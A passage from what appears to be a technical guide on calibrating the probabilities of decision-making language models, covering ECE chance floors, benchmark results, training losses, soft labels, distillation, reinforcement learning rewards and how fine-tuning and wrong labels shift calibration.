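| Four options | 100 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Twelve options | 50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| All | 150 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

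The pooled gap is zero, and because every question has the same confidence, no choice of bins can reveal the error. Calculated separately for each group, the errors are 0.10 and 0.20, well above the averages expected by chance of about 0.04 and 0.05. Khan and Misri found this kind of cancellation in Laya, whose ECE was 0.073 on the pooled questions but averaged 0.143 over four groups.

Groups should reflect differences that might affect the model, such as the number of options, language, text length or customer. Each group needs its own chance floor because it has fewer examples than the full dataset. The signed gap in the last column shows whether the model is too confident or not confident enough, which ECE doesn't show.

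### TypedBench

*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) used the chance floor to test six decision models: Jev, two versions of Laya, and three sizes of Kev, an open family based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Programs generated the test cases, which included support tickets, phishing emails and server logs, and worked out the correct answers from rules stated in the questions. For instance, a ticket's priority starts at 0, 1 or 2 depending on the problem, then rises by one if the customer is angry and by one more if they are a gold or enterprise customer. Because the cases are new, no model can have seen the answers in training.

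The floor is the average ECE over 200 simulations with 15 equal-width bins. With 500 cases, it ranged from 0.002 on questions that a model answered with near certainty to 0.049 on questions where the model spread its probability widely. An ECE of 0.03 could therefore be 15 times the floor on one question and below it on another. Sharma and colleagues report the ratio of the measured ECE to the floor, which averages 1 for a calibrated model and can reach about 1.5 by chance. The ratio shows how clearly an error exceeds chance, but not how large the error is, because the ratio also grows with the size of the test set.

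These are some of the results for Jev:

| Question | Options | Accuracy | ECE / floor | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority of a ticket | 5 | 87% | 2.2 | Underconfident |
| Is this email phishing? | 2 | 98% | 4.3 | Underconfident |
| Type of attack | 5 | 100% | 1.8 | Underconfident |
| Intent of a request to a chatbot | 4 | 96% | 2.8 | Overconfident |

Jev was underconfident on all the main ticket and phishing questions. Gemma 4 31B, a general language model that had to choose an option letter, was right 67% of the time on ticket priority but so overconfident that its ratio was 25.4.

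Underconfidence can cause many false alarms. Sharma and colleagues assumed that a missed phishing email is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.048, the same as in the message sorter. Jev gave nearly all the legitimate emails a phishing probability above that threshold, so 498 of 500 emails were flagged. Its most probable label was correct for about 98% of the emails.

In another test, Sharma and colleagues removed the customer's tier from the tickets, so that two priority levels fitted equally well. A calibrated model would have given each about 50%, but Jev put 89% on its top level on average. It was therefore overconfident on these tickets, although it was underconfident on tickets that determined the priority. An ECE calculated over both kinds of ticket could hide much of this miscalibration.

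Jev is underconfident on TypedBench, but Islam found it overconfident on some banking questions, and Zhuang and colleagues found it overconfident on search results. The difference may arise because a rule determines every answer in TypedBench, while human labels contain mistakes and debatable cases that lower the measured accuracy.

The ratios in TypedBench are also less certain than 500 cases suggest. The simulated floor assumes that the tickets are independent, but they come from only 15 templates. A fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small, old encoder, answered every ticket and phishing question correctly, which suggests the texts are more regular than real messages.

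### Test sets with known probabilities

If a test set is built so that the true probability of each case is known, we can measure the error in each prediction, which we can't do for a single ordinary message.

One case in *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* (2026) describes a bag of 20 tokens, 12 of them red, and asks about a token drawn at random, so the correct probability of red is 0.6. If a model answers 0.4 and the threshold for acting is 0.5, its decision is wrong whichever token was drawn. If the decision were scored against ordinary labels, which record the token drawn, it would count as correct in 40% of the draws.

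For *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) built Sys1Cal-v1 from 92 probability problems, written in a total of 365 versions as prose, tables, counts or ratios. The question in each version is how likely a statement is to be true. Porcedda put every version to Jev ten times in each of its three question formats and compared the average answer with the correct probability.

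| Question format | Average error |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.08 |
| Score on a ten-level scale from false to true | 0.11 |
| Choice between "true" and "false" | 0.24 |

Given the same information, Jev was about three times as far off on choice questions as on yes-or-no questions. In the choice format, it tended to give very high probabilities to statements that were only somewhat more likely true than false. Porcedda suggests that Jev internally assigns some probability to "uncertain" and drops it when the only options are true and false. The evidence for this explanation is a curve fitted to the same 92 problems, so it is weaker than the evidence for the difference between formats.

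These problems contain the numbers needed to calculate the answer, so they test arithmetic more than judgment. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each case in a short memo that omits the probabilities and some of the facts that determine the outcome. The cases are simulated paper reviews, company defaults and an AI system that may be leaking a secret letter. The correct probability follows from the rules of the simulation.

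In the leak simulation, the system leaks half the time by writing the secret letter at a fixed place in a file name. In the other half, that place holds a random letter of the alphabet. Suppose the memo narrows the secret to eight letters, and the letter in the file name is one of them. A leaked letter always matches in this way, while a random letter matches with probability 8/26. The probability of a leak given a match is therefore 1 / (1 + 8/26) = 26/34, or about 0.76.

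Models have to learn these patterns from example memos with known outcomes. Dai and colleagues measure the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the model's expected log loss minus the expected log loss of the true probabilities. Unlike ordinary log loss, it excludes the uncertainty that no model could remove.

Dai and colleagues compared eight decision models with eight generative ones. A generative model had the lowest error in each simulation, but decision models produced 10 of the 14 results that no other model beat on both price and quality.

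More examples didn't always help. On the paper reviews, going from no examples to 50 lowered Jev's divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 but raised that of the generative model GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411. For comparison, predicting 0.79 when the true probability is 0.5 gives a divergence of about 0.20, and predicting 0.87 gives about 0.41.

When the true probabilities are known, we can also test the calibration measures themselves. Dai and colleagues used the true probabilities as input and calculated the largest calibration gap across many overlapping groups of cases. The correct result is zero, but their estimate was positive at every sample size they tried, which gives a direct measurement of the chance floor.

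### What to report

Judging a classifier requires at least the Brier score, the log loss, and the ECE with its binning rule and an interval. Here are these figures for the 100 questions, with the constant program for comparison. The intervals come from a bootstrap over the questions.

| | Classifier | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (yes/no formula) | 0.165 | 0.250 |
| Log loss | 0.523 | 0.693 |
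| ECE, one bin per stated confidence | 0.05 | 0 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for ECE | 0.02 to 0.14 | 0 to 0.11 |
| Chance floor, average | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Chance floor, 95th percentile | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The classifier's interval extends much further above 0.05 than below it, because resampling adds its own chance gaps between confidence and accuracy. Intervals for ECE nearly always exclude zero, as this one does, so comparing the ECE with the chance floor is a better test of whether a classifier is miscalibrated.

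The report should also include a reliability diagram that shows the number of cases in each bin, and the same figures for every group that the company treats differently. For the message sorter, that means a separate diagram for threats, with bin boundaries close to 0.048.

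## Choosing the loss and the training labels

A developer can work out the probabilities a model would output for any combination of loss and labels if it learned its training target perfectly. Real models don't learn it perfectly, and overfitting (training too long on too few examples) can make them overconfident under any loss. But if the target itself is distorted, more data won't help, because it only brings the model's outputs closer to that distorted target.

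### Losses that aim at the true probabilities

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, another name for log loss. Take a group of messages that the model can't tell apart, of which a share p are threats. If the model states q for all of them, the slopes of the two common losses are:

- cross-entropy, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q): slope (q − p) / (q(1 − q))
- squared error, p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²: slope 2(q − p)

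Both slopes are zero only at q = p, so both losses aim at the true probability, as strictly proper scores must.

The two losses differ in how quickly they correct a confident mistake. Suppose a message is a threat, but the model gives that a probability of 0.01. Training changes the logit in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to it, which is 0.99 for cross-entropy and 0.02 for squared error. Cross-entropy therefore changes the logit about 50 times as much, but if the label is wrong, that change is in the wrong direction. For this reason, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) add the two losses in *Narrow Decision Models* when they train a model to route court documents.

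*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) tested adding the Brier score to cross-entropy on a decision model with 1.4 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 72.0%, and ECE fell from 0.104 to 0.093. These gains are small, and the one in ECE may disappear after recalibration. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (Deka, 2026) compared cross-entropy with a mixture of proper scores on a biomedical encoder, and after recalibration neither loss gave clearly better calibration.

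### Class weights

Only 1% of the company's messages contain threats, so a developer may multiply the loss on each threat by a weight to stop the model from neglecting them. As with the reweighted Brier score, a weight of w multiplies the odds that the model aims at by w. A true probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, so with a weight of 10 the model aims at odds of 10 to 9, or 10/19 = 0.526. Dividing the odds by w after training undoes this:

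p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

With several weighted options, subtracting ln wₖ from the logit of each option k before the softmax corrects for the weights. Copying every threat ten times in the training data has the same effect as a weight of 10 and needs the same correction.

Class weights can make a company account for how bad each error is twice, once in training and again in the threshold. If a missed threat is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and the developer gives threats a weight of 20, the classifier will output 0.5 for a message whose true probability of being a threat is 1/21, so the company should escalate at 0.5. If it keeps its threshold of 1/21, it will escalate every message with a true probability above 1/401, or about 0.0025.

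Weights can also correct a training set whose mix of answers differs from the natural one. *ufakzeka-karar* (Teke, 2026) describes an open Turkish decision model with 182 million parameters, trained on examples weighted to match each task's natural mix of answers. If a developer collects equal numbers of threats and refund requests, weighting them to match their real frequencies trains the model toward the right probabilities.

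### Label smoothing and focal loss

Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the labelled option with something less extreme. With strength ε and K options, it takes away a share ε of the target and spreads it evenly over all the options. The best stated probability becomes

q = (1 − ε)p + ε/K

With label smoothing at ε = 0.1 and four options, a certain answer gets 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925, and an impossible one gets 0.025. This hardly matters for refunds but matters a great deal for threats. Over 10,000 messages with 100 threats, the stated probabilities of a threat would add up to 340. The corrected probability is p = (q − ε/K) / (1 − ε), where q is the model's stated probability and K is the number of options. Smoothing may still reduce the measured calibration error of an overfitted model, because the underconfidence it causes partly cancels the model's overconfidence.

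Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already gets right. It multiplies the log loss by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability of the labelled option and γ is often 2. The model's best answer no longer equals p, and it satisfies

p / (1 − p) = φ(1 − q) / φ(q), where φ(q) = (1 − q)^γ / q − γ(1 − q)^(γ−1) ln q

With γ = 0 this reduces to q = p. With γ = 2 and two options, the model moves every probability towards 0.5, so a true probability of 90% becomes 69%. A developer can recover p from q with the formula above. With more options, each pₖ is proportional to 1/φ(qₖ).

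Here are the probabilities that a model would state for one option if it learned each target perfectly.

| True probability | Weight 10 on this option | Label smoothing 0.1, four options | Focal loss, γ = 2, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.034 | 0.154 |
| 0.03 | 0.236 | 0.052 | 0.215 |
| 0.10 | 0.526 | 0.115 | 0.306 |
| 0.90 | 0.989 | 0.835 | 0.694 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 1.000 |

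A message with a 3% chance of being a threat should stay below the company's threshold of 0.048, but all three methods raise its predicted probability above that. None of them changes the order of messages on a yes/no question, so accuracy at a tuned cut-off would not reveal the problem. The corrections are exact only for a model that has learned its target, so the developer should still check the corrected probabilities on held-out messages.

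Teke tried a related idea, giving less weight to easy training examples, and rejected it. The F1 score fell by 2.2 points, although the 95% interval for the change barely included zero.

### Vote shares as labels

When several people label the same message, the developer can train on the shares of their votes. If seven of ten annotators choose refund and three choose account access, the target is 70% refund and 30% account access. These targets are called soft labels, and cross-entropy is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities equal these shares.

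A single label records one choice and doesn't show whether the message was a close call. A model could still learn a probability such as 70% from single labels, but only by seeing many similar messages. A soft label gives the model that probability with just one message, which helps most when the dataset is small.

Training on majority votes gives a model a different target than training on vote shares. If each of five annotators independently chooses refund with probability 0.7, the majority chooses refund 84% of the time. A model trained on vote shares should then predict 0.7, and one trained on majority labels should predict 0.84. Each prediction is correct for its own kind of label, but the model trained on vote shares will look underconfident when the test labels are majority votes.

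Vote shares also measure how much annotators disagree, which can differ from the chance that they are wrong. If all ten annotators miss a veiled threat, the target for "threat of harm" is 0%.

Gan and colleagues used vote shares as training targets where they had them. For questions that the text couldn't answer, they used a target that spread the probability evenly over the options. A single label can't represent this because it puts all the probability on one option. The model still gave firm answers to 17.5% of the 382 test questions of this kind, where "firm" means a probability at least halfway between an even split and certainty (0.75 with two options).

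Antunes and colleagues also allow a set of acceptable answers, with the loss −ln(sum of the acceptable answers' probabilities). For message A, the set could be refund and account access. The loss pushes their total probability towards 100% but is the same however that total is divided between them, so this target can't calibrate the two separate probabilities.

### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). The teacher can label any amount of unlabelled text, and it gives a probability for every option. For example, it might assign 60% to "refund", 35% to "account access", and 4% and 1% to the other two options. These probabilities show that account access was a plausible second choice, which a plain "refund" label would not.

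The student's best prediction for messages it can't tell apart is the average of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives 0.02 to a group of messages of which 10% are threats, the student learns 0.02, and training on more messages labelled by the same teacher only brings its output closer to 0.02. The student would appear perfectly calibrated on a test set labelled by the teacher.

Teke reduced this risk by averaging the probabilities of two teachers from different model families. The teachers agreed on the top answer for 81% of the training examples, and the average is less confident where they disagree. But averaging can't correct errors that both teachers make, and on 255 questions that Teke answered by hand, the pair's top answer matched Teke's only 75% of the time.

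The workflow data used to fine-tune Laya has a similar weakness. Nandakishore reports that each label is the average of three samples from a fairly small teacher model, which missed a duplicate invoice in one case. A new sample from the same teacher matched labels built from the other samples 73.5% of the time. According to the dataset's documentation, a score much above 75% means a model has learned the teacher's quirks. The fine-tuned Laya scores 77%, slightly above that level.

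Deka avoided using a teacher by building 243,000 training decisions from the tags that the US National Library of Medicine attaches to medical abstracts. These labels have their own bias because indexers sometimes leave out a tag that applies. A model that learned the target perfectly would therefore output the probability that an abstract has the tag, which is somewhat lower than the probability that the tag applies.

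### Outcomes combined with human forecasts

Some training labels record whether an event happened. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on both these outcomes and human forecasts. Their Beta-Bernoulli calibrator uses Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. It takes a yes/no question about the future and a larger model's forecast, and returns a corrected probability.

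The calibrator outputs a beta distribution over the probability, with parameters α and β. (The full version uses a mixture of five beta distributions.) The mean, α/(α + β), is the corrected forecast, and the width represents the uncertainty in that forecast. When the calibrator is trained only on outcomes, the loss reduces to cross-entropy on the mean, so it doesn't determine the width. For example, α = 30, β = 20 and α = 3, β = 2 both have a mean of 0.6, so they have the same loss even though the second distribution is wider. A second loss term determines the width by matching the distribution to the spread of human forecasts.

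The questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. There were 7,824 for training and 1,614 for testing, and all the test questions were settled after the models' training data ended. These are the yes/no Brier scores:

| Model that made the first forecast | First forecast | Two-parameter correction | Calibrator, outcomes only | Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts |
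|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.138 | 0.137 |

For the two stronger forecasts, a simple two-parameter correction achieves nearly all of the improvement. Human forecasts lower the score by a further 0.001 to 0.003, but in most rows this is no more than the typical variation between training runs. The calibrator's advantage was clearer on 3,208 questions from another market, Kalshi. Starting from Qwen3-32B's forecasts, it lowered the score from 0.238 to 0.228, while the two-parameter correction raised it to 0.251, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

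The human crowd scored 0.061, far better than any of the models. Part of this lead may come from later information, because the Polymarket figures cover the whole life of each market, including prices set after events had begun to unfold.

Including human forecasts in the loss also biases the model if the crowd is biased. If people forecast 40% for a group of events that happen 30% of the time, the first loss term is lowest at 30% and the second at 40%, so the trained model would predict something in between.

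### Reinforcement learning

Sometimes a company learns only whether the action it took was right. If it routes a message to the refund desk and the desk sends it back, the company knows that "refund" was the wrong label but not which label was right. Reinforcement learning can use this kind of feedback. The model samples an answer from its predicted probabilities, and training raises or lowers the probability of that answer based on the reward it receives.

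Rewarding a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't lead to calibrated probabilities. Suppose refund is correct for 60% of a group of messages and technical fault for the rest. A model that assigns them 60% and 40% and samples its answer from those probabilities earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average. A model that always picks refund earns 0.60, so training pushes the probability of refund towards 100%. Teke tried a reward of this kind, and it scored 10.2 points lower on macro-F1 than cross-entropy and did worse on every calibration measure.

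Subtracting the stated probability from the reward solves the problem. Let c be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The expected update is then

Σₐ qₐ(cₐ − qₐ) ∇ln qₐ = Σₐ (cₐ − qₐ) ∇qₐ = −½ ∇ Σₐ (qₐ − cₐ)²

Here ∇ means the slope with respect to the model's parameters, and the first step uses q∇ln q = ∇q. The last expression is half the downhill slope of the Brier score, so on average the model trains on a proper score. Antunes and colleagues give this derivation and conclude that when the right option is known, training directly on the score reaches the same optimum without the noise of random picks.

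Gan and colleagues tried this reward on SanSi, after a short initial phase of training on ordinary labels. Accuracy was 71.7%, against 72.0% with the supervised loss, and ECE fell from 0.093 to 0.076. But the model gave firm answers to 21.6% of the unanswerable questions, against 17.5% with the supervised loss. Reinforcement learning may not be the reason for the lower ECE, because the two runs also used different scores. The reward corresponds to the Brier score alone, while the supervised loss also included cross-entropy.

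### The recipe reported for Laya

TypeSafe says that it trained Jev with "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but hasn't published the method. The makers of Laya have described theirs, and Deka writes it out as formulas. For each question:

1. Compute the logits and make four copies, each with different random noise added. The standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.4 to 0.1 during training.
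2. Turn each copy into probabilities q and compare them with the teacher's probabilities t. The reward is Σ tₖ ln qₖ (the log score) plus 0.75 times the spherical score, Σ tₖqₖ / √(Σ qₖ²).
3. For ordered scales, subtract the ranked probability score, the average squared gap between the cumulative probabilities of q and t.
4. Subtract the average of the four rewards from each one, and divide by their standard deviation across the batch.
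5. Move the logits towards the noise that scored above average, and add an ordinary cross-entropy step towards t.

The spherical score is also strictly proper, because it depends on the angle between q and t and is highest when they point the same way. The ranked score penalizes errors more when they are further from the right class. Suppose the right urgency is "routine" and the model gives it 50%. The ranked score is 0.125 if the other 50% is on "soon" and 0.25 if it is on "urgent", while log loss is the same in both cases.

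Every part of this recipe trains the classifier toward the teacher's probabilities, apart from a slight blurring by the noise, so it has the same target as plain distillation. Versions that stop lowering the log score once a probability falls below 0.0001 are an exception. *Chinese Decision* (2026) adapts the recipe in this way and does not claim that the combined reward is strictly proper everywhere.

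Deka compared Laya's recipe with plain cross-entropy, using the same encoder, data and training schedule. With two designs of the output layer, cross-entropy scored 2.5 and 3.0 points higher on an accuracy scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. Laya's recipe gave a lower ECE before recalibration (7.0 points against 9.3 in one design), but afterward all the losses gave an ECE between 3.6 and 4.4 points.

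Deka traces the lost accuracy mainly to the division in step 4. As the noise shrinks, the rewards differ less, and dividing by their small standard deviation inflates the update to as much as 15 times its proper size. Deka recovered 1.5 to 2.5 points by dropping the division and comparing each reward with the average of the other three. The test covered only one encoder, with settings taken from Laya, but it gives no reason to prefer the more complicated method when the target probabilities are available.

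### Supervised training against rewards for correct answers

Many developers now train language models with verifiable rewards, which means 1 for an answer that a program can confirm as correct and 0 otherwise. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study that Teke cites, compared this with supervised fine-tuning on three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 500 examples per task and measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token. These are the results for the smallest model:

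| Qwen3-1.7B | Common-sense accuracy | ECE | Content moderation accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.5% | 0.299 | 82.2% | 0.162 |
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 68.6% | 0.074 | 83.7% | 0.035 |
| Verifiable rewards | 73.7% | 0.244 | 87.8% | 0.122 |

Supervised training gave a lower ECE than reinforcement learning in all 12 combinations of model and test set, including those with the two test sets that the models had not been trained on. Reinforcement learning was about 3 points more accurate on average.

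The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because only the models trained with rewards wrote out their reasoning before answering. Yaldiz and colleagues found that this reasoning largely determines the final token. When they replaced a model's reasoning with text that supported another answer, the model switched in 92% to 100% of cases, and its confidence stayed close to 1. The token's probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, which can differ greatly from the chance that the answer is right. Teke's experiment is better evidence that the reward itself does harm, because its models didn't write out their reasoning.

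Yaldiz and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by training the answer token separately. The target gives the answer 100% when it is right and splits the probability evenly over the options when it is wrong. On the common-sense questions, the smallest model kept its accuracy of 73.7% and its ECE fell from 0.244 to 0.160. But even a perfectly trained model would remain overconfident under this target. With two options and an answer that is right 70% of the time, the average target is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the model would learn to give 85% to an answer that is right 70% of the time.

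## Checking what fine-tuning does to calibration

Overfitting can make a classifier overconfident even with a suitable loss and correct labels. In other cases, fine-tuning has made a badly calibrated model almost perfectly calibrated. A developer has to measure calibration during training to find out which is happening.

### How training produces overconfidence

Suppose a model already gets every training message right. For a yes/no question, let m be the margin, the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's. If training multiplies all logits by s, the log loss on that message is

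ln(1 + exp(−s × m))

For any positive margin, the loss keeps falling however large s gets. Training can therefore always lower it by enlarging the logits, even when the model has nothing more to learn about the messages.

Larger logits don't help on held-out messages, because the model gets some of those wrong. In this invented example, the top option's logit leads by 1.5 on every message, and the model is right on all the training messages and 80% of the held-out ones.

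| Logits multiplied by | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Training log loss | 0.201 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| Held-out accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Held-out log loss | 0.501 | 0.649 | 1.202 |
| Held-out Brier score (yes/no) | 0.160 | 0.183 | 0.199 |

The held-out log loss is lowest when confidence is exactly 80%, at a multiplier of 0.92. As confidence increases further, the held-out loss rises while the training loss keeps falling. Accuracy doesn't change, so a developer who tracks only accuracy will miss the rise in held-out loss.

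*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a simple linear classifier with two equally common classes. The direction of the classifier's weight vector determines how well it separates the classes, and the vector's length determines how confident it is. The classifier is calibrated at only one length, and nothing in training keeps the vector at that length.

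Large models show the same pattern. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. ECE reached its lowest value early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. The final model answered 81.3% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.172.

Xie and colleagues also tracked the examples in which an image classifier had low confidence early in training. Its confidence in these examples eventually came close to its confidence in the easy ones. The classifier may have lost the distinction between the two groups, which no rescaling could restore. But large logits alone would also bring the two confidences close together, by pushing both towards 100%.

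### What has changed since 2017

In 2017, Guo and co-authors found that the deep networks of the time were more overconfident than older ones. According to Berta and colleagues, Guo's team also noticed that log loss starts to get worse earlier in training than accuracy does. Later studies, including one by Desai and Durrett in 2020, found that models pre-trained on large datasets were often well calibrated without any correction.

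Pre-training usually goes through a very large dataset once, so the model has little chance to memorise it. Fine-tuning often goes through a small dataset several times, which recreates the conditions that Guo and co-authors studied.

Many developers now start from instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after this training. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points, but ECE rose by 13.1. Putting the question in the model's chat format added another 2.7 points to ECE. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports greater overconfidence in every language tested, including those unlikely to be in the tuning data. A developer who starts from such a model may therefore have a large calibration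 error to remove, in addition to any that fine-tuning adds.

### Laya with more data and more training

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned the decision model Laya 19 times on up to 2,818 labelled examples, for tasks including routing support messages, sorting hardware faults and rating urgency. They tested every version on the same 1,065 held-out items. Laya's own training program goes through the data four times, then fits temperatures (numbers that divide the logits) on a tenth of the examples, held back for this purpose. The calibration errors below were measured after this correction.

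| Training examples | Runs | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 1 | 74.3% | 0.067 |
| 281 | 1 | 74.6% | 0.096 |
| 564 | 2 | 79.8% | 0.041 |
| 987 | 1 | 82.7% | 0.052 |
| 1,413 | 2 | 84.8% | 0.062 |
| 2,108 | 1 | 87.0% | 0.061 |
| 2,818 | 4 | 86.9% | 0.070 |

More data made the model more accurate but didn't make its probabilities more reliable. Accuracy rose from 69.4% before fine-tuning to about 87%, while ECE didn't fall steadily as the data grew. The model was overconfident by 4.8 percentage points with 143 examples and by 6.6 with all the examples. Many of the differences in ECE could be chance, since the two runs on 564 examples had values of 0.053 and 0.030.

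A model trained for four passes over fewer examples also gets fewer updates (adjustments to its parameters). To separate the two effects, Khan and Misri trained longer on two of the small sets, until the models had received about as many updates as the one trained on the full set.

| Examples | Passes | Updates | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 4 | 12 | 74.3% | 0.067 |
| 143 | 54 | 162 | 76.2% | 0.206 |
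| 564 | 4 | 32 | 78.7% | 0.053 |
| 564 | 20 | 160 | 80.6% | 0.131 |
| 2,818 | 4 | 160 | 86.9% | 0.070 |

On 143 examples, the extra passes raised accuracy by 1.9 points, which could be chance (p = 0.145), and tripled the expected calibration error (ECE). A model completely certain of every answer would have an ECE of 0.238 at that accuracy, so this one was not far from the worst case. The error grew with the number of times the model saw each example. The number of updates can't be the cause, because the three versions with about 160 updates had errors ranging from 0.070 to 0.206.

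The built-in correction didn't prevent this. With 143 examples, the program had only 14 to fit its temperatures on. A company with so few labelled messages can't count on automatic recalibration to make up for long training.

For comparison, Khan and Misri trained a logistic regression on weighted counts of words and letter sequences. When trained on all the data, it was about as accurate as Laya, but its ECE was 0.159. So logistic regression, which Fonseca and colleagues used as a well-calibrated baseline, can also be badly calibrated.

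### What wrong labels do

Khan and Misri also replaced some training labels with wrong ones and left the test labels unchanged. In most runs they chose the wrong label at random. In one run they always chose the label that Laya was most likely to confuse with the right one, so, for example, they labeled many login questions as password questions.

| Wrong labels | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence minus accuracy |
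|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 0.070 | +6.6 points |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 0.064 | −4.6 points |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 0.131 | −12.3 points |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 0.244 | −24.3 points |
| 20%, most confusable option | 79.4% | 0.089 | −7.2 points |

Wrong labels made the model underconfident. To see why, let ρ be the share of wrong labels, spread evenly over the other K − 1 options. If an option's true probability is p, the share of labels naming it is

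q = (1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p)/(K − 1)

Cross-entropy trains the model towards q. With four options and 20% wrong labels, an option that is certainly right gets 80% and each of the others gets 6.7%. The right option still ranks first, so accuracy on correctly labelled test messages can stay high while confidence falls to about 80%. The formula for q is the same as for label smoothing with strength ρK/(K − 1). In the message sorter, every harmless message would get a 6.7% probability of being a threat, which is above the company's threshold of 4.8%.

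The results fit this explanation. Average confidence (accuracy plus the last column of the table) was 93.5% with clean labels, and 82.1%, 71.2% and 53.8% when 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels had random errors. These are drops of 11, 22 and 40 points.

However, the built-in recalibration also contributed, because a fifth of the labels used to fit the temperatures were wrong too. A model that is right 83.5% of the time matches only about 68% of such labels (assuming four options), so the fitted temperatures lower its confidence towards 68%. Wrong training targets alone would lower it to about 75%. The measured confidence of 71.2% lies between the two, and no run tested the two causes separately.

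Labelling errors reduce accuracy more when they always give the same wrong option than when they are spread over several. The labels for a clear message are then split 80% to 20% between two options, and with only a few dozen examples per option, the wrong one can more easily come out ahead. When a second language model labelled the test items, its labels differed from the originals on 3.5% of them. On multiple-choice questions, about half of the differing labels were the most confusable option, so some real labelling errors may be of this more harmful kind.

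The change from overconfidence to underconfidence also makes ECE misleading. The run with 10% wrong labels has a slightly lower ECE than the clean runs, although it is underconfident and they are overconfident. If the change is roughly linear, the two errors would cancel at about 6% wrong labels, and the model would look well calibrated by accident. Test labels with the same errors as the training labels would hide the underconfidence completely.

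These numbers may not apply directly to another classifier. One language model wrote and labeled all the training and test items, then screened them in a second pass. The study includes no human labels or real customer messages. Most settings, including all those with wrong labels, had only one run, and every run used the same model and training program. The rise in ECE with repeated passes is still large enough to take seriously, and it matches the mechanism described above. The smaller differences between dataset sizes are much less certain.

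### Cases where fine-tuning improved calibration

*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning nearly eliminated the calibration error. The data came from the Luxembourgish news site RTL.lu, where readers can like or dislike each other's comments. The model had to predict a reader's reaction to a new comment from between 3 and 72 of that reader's earlier reactions.

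Two versions of Ministral 3 were fine-tuned with a single pass over 57,185 cases, then tested on 13,759 cases from other readers. A simple baseline used each reader's past share of likes as the probability that the reader would like the next item.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past likes | 59.0% | 0.248 | 0.064 |
| 3 billion parameters, before | 49.1% | 0.281 | 0.165 |
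| 3 billion parameters, after | 70.9% | 0.188 | 0.009 |
| 8 billion parameters, before | 53.6% | 0.294 | 0.200 |
| 8 billion parameters, after | 75.8% | 0.162 | 0.006 |

Before fine-tuning, both models did worse than the baseline on all three measures, and their Brier scores were worse than if they had always answered 50%. After fine-tuning, the larger model's ECE was 0.0056, and the smaller model's was slightly higher. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.006 by chance on this many independent cases if its confidence were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so the larger model's remaining calibration error is too small to distinguish from zero.

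The 8-billion-parameter model's confidence also became a better guide to whether it was right. Its average confidence rose from 75% to 78% when it was right and fell from 72% to 66% when it was wrong, and rescaling all its original probabilities could not have produced both changes.

The results for predicting which of two research ideas would do better are more mixed. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, fine-tuning improved calibration for only one of the two models trained to answer directly, although the paper describes the lower Brier scores as an improvement in calibration. Llama3.1-8B's ECE fell from 0.155 to 0.121, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.094 to 0.139. Qwen still had the larger gain in Brier score (from 0.251 to 0.168) because it became much better at telling the stronger idea from the weaker one. Miscalibration adds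 the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies to the Brier score. That is at least the square of the ECE (0.139² ≈ 0.02), so recalibration could probably have lowered Qwen's Brier score by another 0.02.

### What separates these cases

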